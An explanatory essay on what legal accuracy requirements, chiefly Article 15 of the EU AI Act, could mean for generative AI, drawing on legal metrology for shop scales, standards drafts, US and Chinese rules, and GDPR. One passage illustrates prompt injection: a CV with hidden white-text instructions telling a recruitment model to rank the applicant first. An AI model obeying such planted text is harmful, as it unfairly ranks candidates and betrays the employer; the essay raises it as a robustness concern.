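# What a legal accuracy requirement could mean for generative AI systems

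## How is an instrument's accuracy established, and how does a generative system differ?

A generative system is a product, such as a chatbot, that uses a trained model to produce text or other content. The term covers the whole product, including the provider's instructions to the model, the search tools the model can use and the filters on its output. Several laws now require AI systems to be accurate. Where the European Union's AI Act discusses how to measure accuracy, it refers to the EU's older law on measuring instruments, which sets the rules for whether a shop scale or an electricity meter is good enough to use in trade.

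Those rules belong to legal metrology, the part of the science of measurement (metrology) that the law relies on when money or safety depends on a reading. They work well enough that few shoppers wonder about the scale. Whether the same methods could work as well for generated text depends on what they involve, and checking a shop scale uses nearly all of them.

### A shop scale from design to use

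When a greengrocer weighs a bag of apples, the *measurand*, the quantity someone sets out to measure, is the mass of the bag. Defining a measurand can require specifying conditions such as temperature. The International Vocabulary of Metrology, which OIML (the International Organization of Legal Metrology) publishes with other bodies, gives the example of a steel rod whose length matters at 20 °C. In a room at 23 °C the rod is slightly longer, so the reading needs a correction. No definition of a measurand includes every detail. The uncertainty this leaves is the *definitional uncertainty*, and no instrument can get below it. For a bag of apples it is negligible.

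The manufacturer of the scale starts by choosing an accuracy class. The European Union's *Directive 2014/31/EU* (2014), which governs scales of this kind, has four classes, from I (special) to IIII (ordinary), and shop scales usually fall in class III (medium). The error limits then follow from the *verification scale interval*, or *e*, which on a shop scale is also the smallest step on the display. For a class III scale with e = 5 g they are:

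| Load on the scale | Limit in units of e | Limit at first verification | Limit in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2.5 kg | ±0.5 e | ±2.5 g | ±5 g |
| above 2.5 kg, up to 10 kg | ±1.0 e | ±5 g | ±10 g |
| above 10 kg, up to 50 kg | ±1.5 e | ±7.5 g | ±15 g |

So at 2 kg a new scale may be wrong by up to 2.5 g in either direction, or 0.125%, and a scale already in use by up to 5 g. These limits are called *maximum permissible errors*. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the vocabulary, defines a maximum permissible error as the extreme value of error that a specification or regulation permits. Because the limit is on the extreme value, it applies at every load in the range, and a scale that is exact at nineteen loads but 40 g out at the twentieth fails.

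Before the model goes on sale, an independent body examines the design and tests a specimen, a step called *type examination*. The scale must stay within its limits from −10 °C to +40 °C, unless the manufacturer specifies another range, which for class III must span at least 30 °C. Tilting the scale, leaving a load on it for hours or moving the load to a corner of the pan must barely change the reading. An electronic scale that detects a significant fault in itself must raise an alarm until someone deals with the fault. Above its capacity plus 9 e (15.045 kg for a 15 kg scale), it must show no weight.

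After the type examination of the design, an independent body checks the individual scales, or the manufacturer does so under a quality system that such a body supervises. This first verification and the type examination together make up the *conformity assessment*, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. Inspectors check the scales again while they are in use, on a schedule set by national law, and apply the doubled limits. OIML (2024) traces the European version of this pattern, type approval followed by initial verification, to a 1971 directive.

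The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU* (2014), the Measuring Instruments Directive, is a related law that covers water meters, taximeters, fuel pumps and several other kinds of instrument. Its basic requirements state the same ideas more generally. The manufacturer states the *rated operating conditions*, which are the range of the measurand and the range of each *influence quantity*. An influence quantity is something, such as temperature, that affects the result without being the thing measured. Within those conditions the error must not exceed the maximum permissible error. Testers normally vary one influence quantity at a time and hold the others steady. Differences between repeated readings must be small compared with the maximum permissible error, and so must differences between readings by different users or in different places. The instrument must stay stable over a period that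 the manufacturer estimates. The manufacturer must also identify and secure any software that is critical to the measurement, and any intervention in it must leave evidence.

### Errors, uncertainty and the chain to the kilogram

An inspector verifies the greengrocer's scale by placing a weight on it whose mass, the *reference value*, is already known. Suppose the weight is 2 kg and the display shows 2,000 g. The scale could still be off by up to 2.5 g, the entire allowance, because the display moves in 5 g steps, and the directive requires a correction for rounding. So the inspector adds weights of 0.1 g, one at a time, until the display jumps to 2,005 g, which happens when the scale's internal reading passes 2,002.5 g. If the jump took 1.5 g of extra weight, the reading before rounding was 2,001.0 g, and the *error* (measured value minus reference value) is +1.0 g.

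Five repetitions might give errors of +1.2, +0.8, +1.1, +0.9 and +1.0 g. Their average, +1.0 g, is an estimate of the systematic error, called *bias*. Their scatter, a standard deviation of about 0.16 g, describes the *precision*, or how close repeated results are to one another. A scale with a wrongly set zero can be very precise but badly biased, because it repeats nearly the same error each time. Precision is called *repeatability* when the procedure, operator, instrument and place stay the same over a short time, and *reproducibility* when places, operators and measuring systems change. Results usually vary more in the second case.

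*Calibration* is comparing the scale with the weight to learn the scale's error. Turning a screw afterwards to remove that error is *adjustment*. In everyday speech people use "calibration" for this too, but OIML warns against confusing the two. An instrument can have a good calibration and a large error, as long as everyone knows the error and corrects for it.

How far can the inspector trust the +1.0 g? *Measurement uncertainty* is the stated spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand (here, the scale's error at 2 kg). An *uncertainty budget* lists every source of it, with sizes and a total. With invented but plausible figures, the budget might have 0.05 g for the reference weight, 0.07 g for the scatter, once averaged over five readings, and 0.25 g for temperature and the placing of the load. If the sources are independent, they combine as the square root of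 the sum of their squares:

√(0.05² + 0.07² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.26 g

Laboratories commonly double such a figure to get an interval that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The result is then +1.0 g ± 0.5 g, well within the limit of ±2.5 g. If the error had been +2.3 g, the interval would have straddled the limit, and the inspector would have needed a decision rule, which determines who bears the risk of a wrong decision. The uncertainty budget also shows that placing the load more carefully would reduce the uncertainty more than using a better reference weight, which would change almost nothing here.

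We can trust the 2 kg weight because a laboratory has calibrated it against a better weight, which another laboratory has calibrated against a better one still. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability* defines *traceability* as the property of a result that can be related to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which contributes to the uncertainty. JCGM cautions that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose or contain a mistake.

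The chain for mass ends at the kilogram. Since 20 May 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed numerical value for the Planck constant, and a few laboratories use delicate experiments to turn that definition into actual masses. Their results differ slightly, so they use an agreed figure. *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), gives the latest one, which took effect on 1 March 2026 after ten institutes had compared their results. According to BIPM, national institutes have to lower the value of their prototypes by 12 µg relative to the old metal kilogram to match it. The agreed figure has a standard uncertainty of 20 µg, or two parts in a hundred million, which is some 60,000 times finer than the shop scale's allowance at 2 kg. So even the best-settled chain in measurement depends on a convention,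 but this does no harm because the laboratories' disagreement is tiny compared with the accuracy anyone further down the chain needs.

### Accuracy "is not a quantity"

After all this, the scale still has no number for its accuracy. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.13 measurement accuracy* defines accuracy as the closeness of agreement between a measured value and a true value of the measurand, and notes that the concept "is not a quantity". One measurement can be more accurate than another if its error is smaller, but it can't have an accuracy of 0.93. An annotation that JCGM added in 2016 partly explains why. People apply the word to a single result, to a set of results that is both unbiased and precise, and to an instrument, and there is no established method for putting a number on accuracy in any of these senses.

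The word "accuracy" also covers both bias and precision, and which matters more depends on the use. Suppose one scale always reads 2 g high and another scatters by 2 g around the right value. Over a year of shopping, a customer would be charged fairly with the second scale but not with the first. The first is better for comparing two bags on the same morning, because its error is the same for both. Anyone who set a single figure for accuracy would have to choose between bias and precision for the user.

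A class III mark on a scale refers to a table of error limits and the conditions under which they apply, rather than to an overall grade of accuracy. The manufacturer must ensure that no error exceeds the specified limit under the specified conditions, and every term in that requirement has a definition and a test. If the directive required only that scales be accurate, an inspector would not know what to check.

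In machine learning, however, "accuracy" is a number, the share of test items a model gets right, so 93 correct answers out of 100 give an accuracy of 93%. A metrologist can accept that number as a measured value, but would ask what it measures, how uncertain it is and what reference it is based on.

ISO/IEC's draft fourth edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), on which national bodies voted until 14 July 2026, moves slightly towards covering such material. It has a new chapter on *nominal properties*, which have no size or order, such as blood group. Determining a nominal property is called an *examination*, which has its own versions of uncertainty, calibration and traceability. Whether a statement is true or false looks like a nominal property. If it is, marking one statement is an examination, and only counting the marks produces a quantity.

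Metrologists have started to discuss AI directly, but the discussion is still preliminary. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) report that, after a workshop in November 2025, the committee's working group on uncertainty wanted a terminology that metrologists and AI researchers could share. Metrologists' own terminology is not entirely settled. In a webinar poll, two thirds of some 450 respondents supported a proposal to redefine measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains about a value after measuring it, but half of the respondents also wanted more justification, and the drafters kept the old definition.

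### How a language model produces an answer

A generative system for text has a language model at its core, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Developers train the model by having it predict the next token across enormous quantities of text, slightly adjusting the numbers each time to make the actual next token more probable. They then train it further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate as good, which turns a predictor of text into a system that answers questions.

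To produce an answer, the system puts the user's question after the provider's instructions and computes the probability of each possible next token. It picks one token, adds it to the text and computes again, many hundreds of times for a page of prose. Many current systems first generate long intermediate reasoning, or run a search and add the documents they find to the text, but they still generate the answer one token at a time.

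Suppose a user asks when a minor bridge opened, and the model assigns a probability of 60% to 1912, 30% to 1921 and 10% to 1910. (This simplifies a little, since a year may take more than one token.) The system normally draws at random according to these probabilities, partly because always picking the most likely token tends to make prose repetitive. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how random the choice is. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and when T is close to zero the system almost always picks the most likely token.

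The same question about when the bridge opened can therefore produce 1912 on Monday and 1921 on Tuesday without any malfunction. Lowering the temperature reduces this variation but does not always remove it, because tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can decide between two almost equally likely options. At a temperature of zero, the system answers 1912 practically every time, even if the bridge opened in another year. In the terms used for the scale, lowering the temperature improves repeatability but does not reduce bias.

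A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported claim that a generative system presents as fact, such as "the bridge opened in 1912" when the bridge opened in 1921. A *claim* is a single statement in an answer that someone can check as true or false. The same process produces both right and wrong years, whereas a fault in a scale means that a part has broken. Picking a token does not in itself involve checking the sentence against the world. If the training text contained a fact often and consistently, the most likely continuation is usually true. For an obscure bridge, the model may have little to go on except the usual pattern of bridge dates, yet the sentence will be just as fluent. Providers can make hallucinations less frequent, for instance by adding a search tool or training the model to admit ignorance, but a language model has nothing as dependable as the alarm that the directive requires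 in an electronic scale.

### The system is the thing measured, and the test is the instrument

A chatbot is more usefully compared to a scale being verified than to a scale in use. Both take an input and return an output in use, but a chatbot that writes a biography is not measuring anything. During verification, the scale is itself measured. The inspector determines its error, using the reference weights and the procedure for applying them as the measuring instrument.

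When a generative system is tested, the system is the thing being measured and the test is the instrument. The test consists of questions, an *answer key* (the set of reference answers that the test treats as correct) and a *grader* (the person or model that marks answers as right or wrong). Questions about calibration, traceability and uncertainty therefore apply first to the test. A low score can come from a bad system or a bad test. For example, if 3 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 97.

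Even with the roles settled, accuracy is easier to establish for a scale than for a generative system. The inspector needs to know one quantity, the scale's error in grams at a given load. An open-ended answer has no single measurand. Even *factuality*, the agreement of claims with the facts, can be counted in different ways. A biography with twenty claims and one wrong date is 95% right if one counts claims and wrong if one counts answers, and neither count includes what the biography left out. Definitional uncertainty, which can be ignored when weighing apples, may be the largest part of the uncertainty budget here. The error limits on a scale also apply to every reading, whereas a test score is an average. A system whose claims are true 95% of the time resembles a scale that is exact at nineteen loads and far off at the twentieth, except that there is no unit like the gram for measuring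 how far off a false claim is.

A 15 kg scale with e = 5 g has a range of 100 g to 15 kg and behaves smoothly across it, so a handful of test loads is enough to establish its accuracy at the others. The questions people ask a generative system have no comparable range or order. A right answer about the capital of France is poor evidence that the system will give the right dose of a drug, and a right answer in English is not always good evidence about the same question in Portuguese. Wording, the length of the conversation and any documents the user pastes in all act as influence quantities, and no one has a complete list of them to vary one at a time. A scale also shows no reading when it is loaded past its capacity, whereas a chatbot will usually try to answer a question that is beyond its abilities.

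An inspector's weight can be traced to the kilogram, but the answer key used to test a generative system has no equivalent standard above it. Some facts have an accepted authority, such as the text of a statute, while on others experts disagree or the right answer changes from month to month. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a paper from the UK's national measurement institute, NPL, argues that these institutes' experience of tracing measurements from a primary standard to the point of use can carry over to the data and algorithms in AI systems. It concedes that the digital counterpart to measurement's physical infrastructure, which has existed for over a century, has yet to be built.

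A generative system on sale in June may not be the one that was tested in March. Scales are regulated on the assumption that little changes. The international requirements and tests for them, OIML's *Non-automatic weighing instruments* (2006), are twenty years old, and a presentation by Delak, of the US standards institute NIST, lists them as in revision. Providers of generative systems replace the underlying model every few months, and they can change the instructions, the search tool or a filter overnight, with nothing like a scale's broken seal to alert the user. A system that answers from web searches can change even if its provider does nothing, because the content of the web changes.

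## Which laws require a generative system to be accurate?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most direct legal demand for accuracy. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The legal category "high-risk" includes, for example, software for selecting job applicants, but not chatbots in general. The United States and China have rules that do cover ordinary chatbots, but these rules are less specific about what a provider must measure.

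### Article 15 clause by clause

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act sets no figure for an "appropriate level" of accuracy. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the Act doesn't clearly define accuracy either. *Recital 74* comes closest to setting a standard, by tying the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but it is part of the preamble, which explains the law and isn't binding.

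Both standards can change. The intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a vendor whose website promises good shortlists "in any industry" has widened the purpose that its system's accuracy must suit. The state of the art changes as competitors improve, so an error rate that is appropriate for an AI system in 2027 may be too high for a new one in 2029, whereas the error limits for a shop scale don't depend on how good competing scales are.

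The same paragraph requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. This matters whenever a provider replaces the underlying model, but "consistently" could mean that the overall score must not fall or that the system must keep answering particular questions correctly. Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 930. The new model may have gained 70 correct answers and lost 40, which makes the product worse for a user who relied on those 40, even though the score rose.

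The second paragraph requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks (shared tests with fixed scoring rules) and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. Recital 74 cites the two directives on weighing and measuring instruments as laws that aim to ensure accurate measurements and fair trade. It does not apply them to AI or mention maximum permissible errors or traceability. The link to metrology is therefore advice about whom the Commission should consult and what it might learn from them.

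Under the third paragraph, providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. This resembles the class mark on a scale, except that the law sets the limits that the mark stands for, while an AI provider chooses the metric, the test and the level. Article 13 of the Act narrows this choice a little, because the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy, similar to the rated operating conditions of a measuring instrument. Even without a legal limit, a declared figure is useful if the declaration describes the test well enough for a customer or an authority to repeat it and hold the provider to the result.

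The last two paragraphs of Article 15 cover robustness and cybersecurity, which are hard to separate from accuracy in a generative system. An applicant might hide an instruction in white text in a CV, telling the model to rank the applicant first. A tool that scores well on CVs without hidden instructions could still follow the instruction. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to limit feedback loops, which could arise if a recruitment tool learned from shortlists it had proposed.

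Annex IV of the Act also requires providers to list their metrics in the technical documentation, justify them for the particular system, and give the overall expected accuracy as well as the accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons. Frohnapfel and colleagues read "specific persons" literally, though the phrase could also be read as requiring only figures by group. Developers can often train several models with nearly the same overall accuracy that decide individual cases differently, so an applicant whom one model rejects might have passed with another. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore propose that providers train comparable models, measure how often these disagree about each person, and make the results available to the organisation using the system. A similar problem arises with a single generative model, which can produce two different assessments of the same CV on two runs.

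The Commission also defines accuracy in its *standardisation request*, the formal order for technical standards under the Act. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) quotes the request's definition of accuracy as the "capability of the AI system to perform the task" for which its makers designed it. The request separates this from "statistical accuracy", the share of correct predictions. Factuality is then only one part of accuracy. A recruitment tool could write summaries in which 98% of the claims are true and still be inaccurate in the Act's sense if the other 2% concern the qualifications the decision depends on.

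### Which generative systems count as high-risk, and from when

According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, high-risk systems are the only category with a direct legal obligation of accuracy. A system becomes high-risk either by serving a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement or access to public services, or by being a regulated product, or the safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under existing EU product law, as many medical devices do.

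A tool that uses a language model to filter applications and evaluate candidates clearly falls under Annex III. The same model in a general chatbot does not, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their health or their legal rights. Cooley, a law firm, lists what applies to chatbots instead, chiefly a duty to disclose that the user is dealing with an AI system. The providers of the underlying general-purpose models have obligations of their own, but no counterpart to Article 15. (EU data-protection law has a separate accuracy principle for information about people.)

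An employer who pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking falls between these two cases. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of a provider. The employer could then have to declare the accuracy of a product whose workings it can't inspect. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common format, may fall outside the high-risk category, but its provider must still register it.

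The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, postponed it, partly because standards were late, according to its preamble. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude functions that solely assist users or add convenience. An assistant that only answers questions about an appliance's manual would therefore probably not count as a safety component.

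*EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains that an Annex III system on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. This exemption could last for years for a machine with a fixed design, but it may last only until the next model replacement for a generative system, if authorities treat a new model as a substantial modification.

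### A standard that has barely begun

Providers will look for the details that Article 15 omits in *harmonised standards*, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a system following it meets the corresponding legal requirements, and they bear the burden of showing otherwise. Providers can also prove compliance in another way.

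The standard for accuracy has had a confusing history. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), published in February by the European Trade Union Confederation, described a draft called prEN 18229 in two parts, the second of which covered accuracy and robustness. The working group had a final version of that part ready to send to the Commission, ahead of the *enquiry*, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. During the following six months the committee divided the two parts into five:

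| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject in February 2026 | Subject by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
| 3 | – | Human oversight |
| 4 | – | Accuracy |
| 5 | – | Robustness |

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for Parts 4 and 5. That was two days after the accuracy requirement would have taken effect under the original timetable.

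Neither page explains the split, but it may follow the Commission's request. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts from an EU-funded standards programme, lists logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness as five separate items in the request, and the new parts match them one for one. Separate parts would also let the Commission approve an easy standard without waiting for a hard one. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that Part 1, on logging, entered its enquiry alone in May. If that was the motive, the committee expected accuracy to take longer.

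The renumbering can mislead providers because DIN still lists the draft of Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", even though the abstract is about transparency.

The draft has sixteen months, from the start of Part 4 to December 2027, to go through the enquiry, publication and the Commission's review. The earlier text on accuracy should give the drafters a head start. The enquiry on another standard for the Act, on quality management, ended in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, as ETUC reported. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, nevertheless lists that standard as published by July. This is some reason to think the deadline can be met, although quality management is a more familiar subject than the accuracy of AI.

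StandICT.eu describes Part 4 as a source of terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. An international draft, ISO/IEC 23282, covers more detailed methods for language. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards association, invited comments on it until 4 November 2026. The contents list in DIN's German and English edition, *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026), gives the draft's automatic metrics for generated text. They include BLEU and ROUGE, which count words or word sequences shared with a reference text; BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words; and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model.

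Metrics that compare an output with a reference text don't check whether the output is true. For example, if the reference is "The bridge opened in 1921", the false answer "The bridge opened in 1912" shares four of its five words and scores 0.80 out of 1 on the simplest version of ROUGE, which counts matching single words. The true answer "It has carried traffic since 1921" shares only the year and scores 0.18. Such metrics were useful for comparing translation systems, where a good output stays close to a reference, but they are poor evidence of factual accuracy.

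The draft also covers human evaluation and criteria for classifying errors, which could accommodate a check of factuality. But several of the human protocols it names, such as rhyme tests, come from work on speech and sound quality. Newer projects address the problem more directly. ETUC reports international work on a framework for evaluating large language models and a proposal on conformity assessment of "functional correctness", while Portail Qualité lists guidance on the output quality of generative applications.

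### Four choices behind a declared figure

Even if the standards arrive on time, a provider would still have to decide what to measure and how much error to accept. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide this decision into four choices, which they call "techno-normative" because each is a technical step that involves a judgement about whose errors matter. Their example is an app that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from photographs of moles.

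The first step is to choose the metrics. If 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8% of the time but finds no cases. Its *recall*, the share of real cases that it finds, is therefore zero. *Precision* in machine learning is the share of the app's alarms that are correct, which differs from its meaning in metrology. A provider could also count one missed cancer as equal to, say, fifty false alarms. The provider would then be weighing the value of early treatment against that of a dermatologist's time, and some ethicists doubt that anyone can measure the two on one scale.

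The second choice is how to balance the metrics. If app A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, and app B has the reverse, both score 0.64 on F1, a common combined metric. On F2, which gives more weight to recall, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.78. A provider that declares only a combined score has traded missed cancers against false alarms on the patient's behalf, in a way the patient can't see. Reporting the metrics separately makes the trade-off visible, but someone must still decide how low each may go.

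The test set should resemble the people who will use the app, and a developer can match it to the population by sex, age or skin colour. Matching every combination of these takes a very large data set, so a group such as older women with dark skin may be too small to assess even when the proportions for each trait are right. The provider must also decide how to estimate uncertainty. A common method is *bootstrapping*, in which the provider draws many new test sets from the original one and measures how much the score varies, but this gives no information about people the original set left out.

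The threshold is the fourth choice and the most openly political. If the app replaces a dermatologist, it should arguably perform at least as well as one, which leaves open whether the standard is the average dermatologist or the best. If it only helps general practitioners decide whom to refer, a lower threshold may be enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also ask how much of the uncertainty interval must lie above the threshold. The inspector's decision rule addresses the same question, but here no directive sets the limit.

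Accuracy is easy to measure in melanoma detection because each photograph has a right answer that a laboratory can confirm. There is no such answer for whether a recruitment tool is right to describe someone as a "strong candidate" in a written assessment. Measuring the tool against past hiring decisions would reward it for repeating the recruiters' prejudices.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standards to specify how to select, measure, validate and document metrics, but to leave the value judgements to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the Act. They argue that European standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions, that uses differ too much, and that scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. Details of the drafts made public since then support this view. A standard that is not specific to any sector can hardly set one error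 limit for recruitment and another for medical devices, and the contents of ISO/IEC 23282 resemble a list of metrics arranged by task.

However, they go too far in concluding that prescriptive metrics "cannot work". The limits for shop scales are also value judgements, about how large an error a shopper must put up with, and legislators wrote them into a directive. This was possible because the task was narrow and everyone measured the error in grams. A similar limit might be possible for a narrow generative task, for instance on the share of medicine doses that a transcription tool may get wrong. Their argument does show that one limit can't serve every high-risk use, and that standards committees are the wrong people to set the many limits that would be needed.

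Procedure also shapes values more than the division suggests. A standard that required separate figures for missed cases and false alarms, each with an uncertainty interval, would not set the threshold but would make a bad one harder to hide. The presumption of conformity is a greater danger. A provider could follow every procedural step, pick a lenient threshold, and still be presumed to have "appropriate" accuracy. Each cited standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. Whether that annex lists the word "appropriate" as covered may matter more than any metric in the standard.

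### Truth in American procurement and Chinese regulation

President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells US federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". Truth-seeking requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

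Unlike Article 15, this principle applies to a general chatbot if a federal agency is buying it. It also mentions uncertainty, which Article 15 does not. But the order contains no metric, test or error limit, and it lets vendors show compliance through documents such as their instructions to the model and their evaluation results. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, added details in its memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025. Agencies had to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026 and write the principles into contracts. They must obtain at least the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

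An agency that finds a breach can end the contract and, after giving the vendor reasonable time to fix the problem, charge it the cost of removing the system. That is a serious penalty for breaching a vague duty. All models make some false claims, so a strict reading would put every vendor in breach, while a lenient one would require little beyond good documentation. Without an agreed test, the agency could decide the matter by its own view of what is true, which is a particular worry because the order's stated targets are ideological.

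China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with six other agencies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. An April 2023 draft went far beyond this duty to make an effort and required the content itself to be true and accurate, which no provider of a language model could have guaranteed.

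The same article of the Measures requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits a range of political content, along with false and harmful information that other laws forbid. The rules can therefore prohibit a true answer about a forbidden subject and may allow a false one about a harmless subject. Article 4 contains no figures, but a related Chinese standard sets numerical thresholds for testing.

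### A general duty to tell the truth

None of these laws gives an ordinary European chatbot user a right to a system that tries to be truthful. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposes a way to fill this gap. They are concerned about "careless speech", their term for plausible, confident answers with small factual errors, misleading references or missing caveats. A single such answer may do too little harm to give anyone a reason to sue. Over millions of conversations, they argue, these answers could degrade science, education and a democratic society's shared stock of facts.

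"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" examines European human rights law, the AI Act and the laws on online platforms and product liability, and finds only limited, sector-specific duties to tell the truth. It proposes a legal duty modelled on those of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries. Providers of both specialised and general-purpose language models would have to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes, so that no company or ministry alone would decide what counts as true.

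The main objection to a general duty of truth concerns free speech. Democracies punish some falsehoods, such as fraud and defamation, but don't forbid falsehood in general. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression can protect people who pass on information even when they strongly suspect it is untrue. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and the leading opinion rejected the idea that false statements lose constitutional protection merely by being false. A general duty of truth would also require someone to decide what is true, and governments have often used that power against their critics.

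One reply is that a chatbot has no opinions to protect and that the duty would fall on a company selling a product. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat it as such. But even if the provider has no right to speak through its product, users have an interest in receiving information. A provider could most easily satisfy a strict duty of truth by making the system refuse any question on which experts disagree, and users would then lose accurate answers as well as careless ones.

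The objection is much weaker against a duty of care than against a duty to be right. A law could require providers to measure how often their systems make false claims, publish the results and correct known errors, without penalising each false sentence. A regulator could check this work for dates, doses and the text of statutes without taking sides in a public controversy. On disputed questions, such as the origin of a pandemic or the effects of a minimum wage, it could reasonably require only that the system describe the disagreement fairly. The regulator would then have to judge what is fair, which raises part of the same objection.

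## When does a single false answer break the law?

Article 15 of the AI Act treats accuracy as a property of a whole system, whereas data-protection and defamation law deal with the truth of a single statement. A man whom a chatbot falsely describes as a murderer may have a legal claim even if every other answer the chatbot gave that day was correct.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, separates the two senses in its guidance on AI, using "accuracy" for the legal principle that personal data must be correct and "statistical accuracy" for the share of answers a system gets right. According to the guidance, a system doesn't need 100% statistical accuracy to comply with the principle, but organisations should record outputs that are statistically informed guesses as such. This approach works well for a credit score, which everyone understands to be a prediction,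 but less well for a chatbot, because a sentence about a murder conviction reads as a report of fact.

Some arithmetic shows why a good error rate doesn't make the legal problem go away. Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day, and one wrong answer in 10,000 (an invented figure) falsely accuses a real person of something serious:

| Share of answers that are right | Wrong answers per day | False accusations per day |
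|---|---|---|
| 91% | 90,000,000 | 9,000 |
| 99% | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | 10 |

The 91% in the first row is a real figure from the startup Oumi's test of Google's search summaries, cited in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Moving from the first row to the last would be a large improvement, but each of the ten people still falsely accused every day would have the same grounds for complaint as before. An ordinary test would probably miss these false accusations. At 99.9% accuracy, they occur once in ten million answers, so a test of 10,000 typical questions has about a 0.1% chance of producing one.

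### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking account of what the data are for. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. The law therefore requires both that the data be accurate and that the organisation take every reasonable step to fix errors. It isn't obvious how to apply both requirements to a product that makes some false claims however carefully its provider works.

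The privacy organisation noyb announced a complaint to the Austrian data-protection authority because ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure (*ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*, 2024). Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune that he was the public figure (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, the company replied that it could block data for prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

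This reply has a technical reason. A clerk can correct a date of birth in a database by overwriting a field, but a language model has no such field and may give two users two different wrong dates. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, so the right to correction applies to the system's inputs and outputs but not to the model. Even on that view, OpenAI would have to do something about the output. For example, it could have the system decline to state this one date, which is a much narrower measure than blocking the name.

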